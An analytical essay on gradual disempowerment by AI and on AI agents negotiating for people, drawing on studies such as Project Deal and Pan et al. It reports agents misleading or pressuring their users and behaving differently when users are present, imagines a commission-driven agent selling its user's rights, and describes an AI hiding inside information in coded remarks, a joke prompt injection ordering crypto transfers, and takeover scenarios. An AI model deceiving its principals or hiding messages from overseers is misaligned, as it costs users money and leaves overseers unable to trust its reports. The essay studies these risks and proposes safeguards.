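Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that competition would be strong enough to sideline everyone. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI. If developers manage to build AI that does what people want, their leaders could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control. Because these leaders would be few and would deal with each other repeatedly, they could probably agree to hold back. Davidson guesses that it is about ten times more likely that a few people end up with extreme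 power, or that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, than that well-aligned AI leaves every human powerless. He admits that his notes are rough.

His argument gets weaker as the number of competitors grows. When he tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. In this scenario, people come to accept AI systems spending resources on their own projects, and the careful minority invests its money but holds a shrinking share of the total. People who want many AI systems so that none can dominate are asking for conditions close to these.

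### Owners, customers and voters

Davidson also questions whether AI systems would end up owning anything. People may stop earning wages, but if AI systems can't own property, all income goes to the humans who own the companies. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Human owners would also be the main customers for culture, and few of them would pay for ideas that promote their own deaths.

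This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose influence. But it doesn't show that an ordinary person would pass the share test, because Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence to a small group of owners and officials. A 2026 law paper, *How to Count AIs*, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will keep these powers in law, but the government in the example above could ignore an election at a cost of 6.

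Duvenaud gives a historical reason to doubt that owners keep their position. He told Rob Wiblin in an interview that before the Industrial Revolution the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Still, many landowners stayed rich for generations, and they fell behind partly because other people owned the factories. Today's shareholders own the AI companies, so the parallel fits homeowners without shares better than it fits investors.

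In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson objected to an earlier story of this kind, in which Christiano imagined AI systems pursuing measurable targets until people lost any real influence over society. Hanson replied that economists have long studied what happens when people pay others to act for them. Agents can exploit what their employers can't see, but he knew of no research finding that smarter agents are worse for their employers, all else equal. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. He imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing advisers to manage the kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones.

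Some real child monarchs kept their power and others lost it. Louis XIV became king of France at four and later ruled in person for more than 50 years. Edward V of England was twelve when his uncle, who was governing for him, took the throne in 1483, and the boy was never seen again. Hanson's argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that capable AI advisers must leave people worse off. But the economic models behind it rarely include an agent who understands the world much better than its employer. Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, such as being able to coordinate easily, and this fits the agents on the Hugging Face message board fairly well.

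He was answering Christiano, and his reply barely addresses the argument made by Critch and Kulveit. In the same post, he calls it a well-known concern that AI systems might save their earnings and eventually control most capital. This could happen even if every agent served its employer honestly.

### Would people notice in time?

Competition has raised living standards for two centuries, largely because companies could win by selling people better or cheaper things. The companies in Critch's story also do this at first. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition worked this way because people were both the workers and the customers. In their milder scenario, people may keep growing richer while deciding less and less of what the economy does, so living standards alone might not reveal the problem.

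The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, because organisations and laws take time to change. That would give people time to correct mistakes. Davidson similarly argues that people can study a gradual loss of influence as it develops and use AI to help fix it, whereas a coup may succeed before anyone can respond.

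In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although strikes, protest movements and political conflict have shaped how people adopted earlier technologies. He thinks the biggest disruption might come from people reacting to what they expect AI to do, much as a rumour can cause a bank run. The criticism is fair, but to help, the reaction has to come early, while companies still need workers.

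Even steady progress in AI could cause sudden change. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If companies mix people and machines, they can reduce the human share little by little. If an industry is divided between companies staffed only by people and companies staffed only by machines, a small improvement in AI can put all the human companies out of business at once. An accountant at one of the human companies might see no warning there until it closed.

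*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people's loss of influence is permanent only if they also lose every realistic way to regain it. Suppose a ministry lets AI decide benefit claims. The ministry can take the work back while it still employs people who know how to judge a claim. Once those people have retired and nobody remembers the procedure, the minister still has the legal right to take the work back but no practical way to do so.

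### Signs in late 2026

AI companies are the most likely place for a production web to begin, since their software helps build their next product. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads about a quarter of its AI research, which fits the first step of Critch's story, but the estimate doesn't measure whom that research serves. Anthropic sells mainly to people and the companies they run, and people there still supervise the research.

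Other companies have attributed staff cuts to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 workers in February 2026, and that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents. Such announcements are weak evidence that AI is sidelining people, because a company that overhired has an incentive to blame technology, and both companies still need people to operate.

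Shopping agents come closer to doing business online without human involvement, but they still make few purchases. Over the long Black Friday weekend, people used agents to place about $20 million of orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, according to Enter.co's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Stripe handled about $40 billion of payments in the same period a year earlier, 2,000 times as much. The fraud-prevention company Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous peak season, when there were almost none. According to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found that agents ordered from 55 percent of the retailers it examined but made well under 1 percent of purchases.

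People are also keeping close control of their money. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

Sellers still decide which agents to let in, and their reasons look a little like Critch's story. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, but is reportedly considering letting it back in. In Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, an analyst describes brands that want more control but fear missing out on sales. The pressure is mild so far, and people still control both the buying and the selling.

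The closest thing to machines trading with each other may be the 68.3 million payments that agents made on blockchains in the third quarter. COINTURK puts their total value at $3.7 million, or about 5 cents each. These agents were probably still spending on someone's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make, but these figures measure neither.

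## Could AI representatives give humans a place in the bargaining?

The tribe in Ruthenis's story lost because the two nations kept changing the deal while it was away. If the tribe could have sent an AI agent to every meeting, it would have had a say each time. Several writers hope that agents like this could put some of the AI systems in a balance of power on the side of humans.

### An advocate for everybody

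The most detailed proposal is in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay Séb Krier wrote in a personal capacity while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without a regulator. Bargaining rarely is, because people have to find each other, haggle and enforce what they agreed.

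Krier thinks AI agents could do all this for almost nothing. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a longer route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. The agents of 10,000 residents could also instantly join together and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions.

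The user controls this agent, but only within the law and the terms of the company that provides it. Krier expects competition to stop companies from abusing their position, because users would leave an agent that served them badly. Governments would give vouchers to people who couldn't afford a good agent and enforce the contracts. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) similarly imagines AI agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate on people's behalf.

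### Two neighbours and a drum kit

Suppose Anna plays the drums every Saturday evening and would give up an evening for $30. Her neighbour Ben has a baby and values a quiet evening at $50. If the law allows Anna to play, any payment from Ben between $30 and $50 leaves both better off. Two equally skilled agents might settle on $40, so that each neighbour gains $10.

If the law entitles Ben to quiet instead, Anna would have to offer him at least $50 for something worth only $30 to her, so they make no deal and Ben gets his quiet without paying. The evening is quiet under both rules, but Ben is $40 better off under the second. Krier accepts that agents can't settle who should start with which right, and leaves this to existing law and democratic politics. He also accepts that wealth affects the result. If Anna had the right to play and Ben could spare only $20, she would keep playing.

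Now suppose that Anna may play and has a much stronger agent than Ben. Her agent works out from how Ben's agent raises its offers that he would pay almost $50, so it holds out for $48. Anna gains $18 and Ben gains $2. He is still better off than without a deal, so he may never suspect that he did badly.

A company with its own interest could do more damage. Suppose the company behind Ben's agent takes a 10 percent commission on every payment the agent arranges. It earns $4 if Ben pays $40 and $4.80 if he pays $48, so it gains when he pays more. If Ben has a right to quiet, the company earns nothing unless he sells it. Its agent might therefore persuade him that he doesn't mind the drums much, and sell his quiet evening to Anna for $25. If the evening was worth $50 to him, he would have been better off without an agent.

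A weak but loyal agent loses part of what Ben could have gained. A disloyal one can take things he already had.

Even a perfect agent can't give Ben a bargaining position. Suppose the noise comes from the cooling fans of an AI-run data centre, and running them is worth $5,000 a week to its owner. If Ben has a right to quiet, equally skilled agents might agree that the owner will pay him $2,525, while a weak agent might accept $100. If the owner has the right to make noise, it would want at least $5,000 to stop, and Ben's agent could get him nothing.

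### Did stronger agents get better terms?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent got $100 to spend. For a week the agents advertised and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and the employees then exchanged the goods sold in one of them, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

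In two of the markets, including the real one, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

| | Opus agents compared with Haiku agents |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | about 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
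| Average fairness rating of deals (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

The median price was $12, so the stronger agent was worth about a fifth of the price of a typical item. In one case Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

The people with weaker agents barely noticed. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference, but it gives little reason to think they reliably can. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to the results, so people with weaker agents couldn't make up for the disadvantage that way.

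The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and their employer had made all the agents. A merchant would probably bargain harder than a colleague. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of simulated consumer sales, also found that the side with the weaker agent loses money. Even a small loss per sale would add up if shoppers used small models on their own devices against merchants with large models in data centres.

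Krier answers worries about inequality by arguing that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a bargaining agent, unlike a phone, is less useful when the other side has a better one. Ben lost $8 only because Anna's agent was better than his, so a voucher that buys him a decent agent won't protect him if she can buy an excellent one. A reader of Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute likewise objected that a world of contracts for everything might favour the rich, who would have better agents. *Guardian Angels*, a mid-2026 proposal on Gwern Branwen's website for personal AI that protects its user, predicts that a startup would sell it first to people such as CEOs and researchers.

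As a remedy, *AI Mediators* (2026) argues for mediating how people design bargaining agents, to promote fairness and social welfare. A mediator might learn Anna's and Ben's limits in confidence and propose $40, regardless of whose agent is stronger. But both neighbours would have to trust the mediator.

### Did the agents stay loyal?

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, such as selling a bicycle or agreeing on a contractor's hourly rate. The same model played both sides. In some runs, an agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult a user, played by another language model, who also had to approve the deal. The user could see what the agent reported but not the messages between the two agents.

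Agents earned 13.7 percent more on average when their users were involved. About half of this gain remained when the user only talked to the agent before the negotiation, and none remained when the user answered every question with "I'll leave it to you."

But in 14.3 percent of the negotiations where the user was involved, the agent misled or pressured the user. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. Another told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's offer instead, and blamed "the system". Agents also became more likely to present a user's flexible wishes as fixed demands, which could lose the user a deal.

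The rate of misleading or pressuring the user ranged from 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. If each negotiation carries the same independent risk, someone whose agent has the average rate has a 79 percent chance of at least one incident in ten negotiations. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the chance is 15 percent. The gap between models suggests that developers can greatly reduce this risk.

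This looks more like carelessness than betrayal. The misbehaviour had almost no correlation with how much the agents earned for their users, and an AI judge, not a person, identified it. Unlike Ben's agent, none of the agents worked for a company that gained from deceiving the user. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how an agent would behave if it had a reason to be disloyal.

### Defensive AI that people run themselves

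Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would avoid such companies by letting people run their own AI. He makes the case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which one AI system gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading system enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

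For example, he estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. A disease that each patient would have passed to 15 people would then reach fewer than one on average and die out. People wouldn't need a perfect defence, because an AI system that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

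Buterin wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them, as a defence against manipulation. A person facing a superintelligent persuader could then use her own, slightly weaker system to analyse its claims. He also wants AI technology to spread widely enough that no system gets far ahead, and he regards a race to build one well-meaning dominant system as dangerous in itself.

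In this version the user controls the representative because it runs on her own computer. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin describes keeping the model and files on his own machines and confining each program so that it can do little harm. The post includes a joke instruction telling any AI system that reads it to send away its owner's cryptocurrency. The weakness is real, since an agent that reads other people's messages may obey instructions in them.

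Running a model at home stops a company from reading its user's files or quietly changing the agent, but it doesn't remove anything the developer trained into the model. It also means using a weaker model, since most people can't run the largest ones themselves, and the models that anyone could download were some way behind the leaders in September 2026. Someone who wants an agent under her own control may therefore have to accept worse deals, like those Haiku's users got.

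Buterin's defences work only if local authorities control physical security and the leading AI system can't hack every defence at once or control what people read. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, objects that AI systems would also make the defences. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best systems are all allied, so they could supply poor filters and vaccines, or none. This is a strong objection if only a few companies make capable AI, because people would need AI systems outside the alliance to trust the defences. Even with trustworthy defences, a city protected from infection and hacking might lose to an army of robots.

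### Public AI and the "Digital Gorilla"

A government could also represent people by running AI systems that check private ones. Evans and colleagues want governments to build values such as transparency and due process into these systems. Without such systems, they warn, the US financial regulator will be relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI trading platforms that collude. They also want private AI systems and other branches of government to check the government's systems.

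Elected officials, or the agencies under them, would control such a system. That helps people only while officials still have to answer to them, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes could use its auditors for other purposes. A government might also buy its AI from one of the companies it is supposed to audit. Buterin worries that governments will get lazy and all depend on Palantir, an American data-analysis company. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argues for public funding of open models whose origins and biases anyone can check. This would make capture easier to spot, but it could still happen.

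Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems have stopped being tools and become a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They define an actor as something that others treat as making decisions, have to plan around and cannot easily bypass. Their example is a bank that freezes a customer's account because its fraud-detection system flagged it. They don't claim that such systems are conscious. They want checks and balances among all four actors, with people taking part mainly as citizens and members of organisations, not through AI representatives.

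Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' most useful point here is that AI systems have only borrowed authority. They report that a British system for detecting welfare fraud flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Claimants had no real way to contest this, because the staff they dealt with relied on the same system. A government can apologise and reform after a mistake, but an AI system depends on people to repair trust in it. They therefore call for oversight bodies, audits and ways to appeal. For example, someone needs the power to cancel the deal if Ben's agent sells his quiet evenings.

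But treating AI as a single fourth actor hides differences among AI systems that matter to a balance of power. A bank's fraud-detection system works for the bank, so it may add to the power of enterprises more than it limits it. The three AI systems that divide the humans' 10 units would also count as one actor, although the humans' safety depends on whether the systems oppose each other. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do recognise that their fourth actor includes many different AI systems.

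### Who makes the representative trustworthy?

A balance among AI systems was appealing partly because nobody had to work out how to make a machine good. Relying on AI representatives gives up some of that advantage, because at least some AI systems must serve the people they represent. A disloyal representative is worse than none, since it has information about its user's bargaining limits and can agree to things in her name.

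Giving people trustworthy AI representatives still requires less than making every AI system safe. If some developers are careless, people could use agents from a careful one, as long as those agents were capable enough to bargain effectively with the others. This fails if the careful developer's methods have the same hidden flaw as everyone else's, or if people can't tell which developer was careful.

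An imperfect representative might be good enough, for example if a bloc of partly aligned AI systems all at least want people to stay alive. Foresight Institute recommends combining several ways of controlling an agent: choosing it carefully, inspecting how it works, restricting what it may do, explaining what the person wants, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Each method can fail, but the others may make up for its weaknesses.

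Restrictions are the most dependable option for Ben, because they don't require a loyal agent. His bank could refuse any payment above $45, which would rule out the $48 deal, and a rule could prevent the agent from selling his legal rights unless a human adviser had visited him. Ordinary software and people would enforce both.

Monitoring is harder. Users in Pan and colleagues' experiment had to approve every deal, but this gave them little protection when their agent had given them false information. The judge in the experiment found the false reports by checking the messages between the agents, so a second AI system with the same access could have warned the users. That system should come from a different developer, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

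Agents could still hide what they tell each other. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had bad inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but was allowed to talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers didn't understand the remark, but another AI system recognized the warning. Ben's agent could reveal his $50 limit in the same way.

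### Would competition weed out bad agents?

Krier expects users to identify agents that exploit them and quickly switch to others, but the experiments so far suggest that users would struggle to do this. Anthropic's employees rated the weaker agent's deals just as fair as the stronger agent's, and Pan and colleagues found that agents that misled their users earned about as much as honest ones. A user who compares only prices would have no reason to avoid the dishonest agents.

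Independent testers could compare agents in ways that ordinary sellers can't. Anthropic found the gap between its models by putting the same people's goods through several markets at once. A consumer organisation could run this test on every agent for sale and publish the results. It would have to read the agents' messages as well as compare prices, and it could still miss an agent that behaved well only when it detected signs of a test.

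Users must also be able to leave. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, points out that companies will design agents and make money from them, and much depends on whether the agents work within one platform or across several. A shopping agent that works only in one company's shop can't threaten to buy elsewhere. Krier wants people to control the profile an agent builds about them, which would make it easier to take that profile to a competitor.

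These checks suit small, repeated deals like the one over Anna's drums. If Ben's agent serves him badly for a month, he loses a little money and can replace it. The checks would work much less well for a single negotiation over how much land or computing power humans get to keep. A disloyal agent would have good reason to serve people faithfully in every small deal before that negotiation, and people couldn't replace it afterwards.
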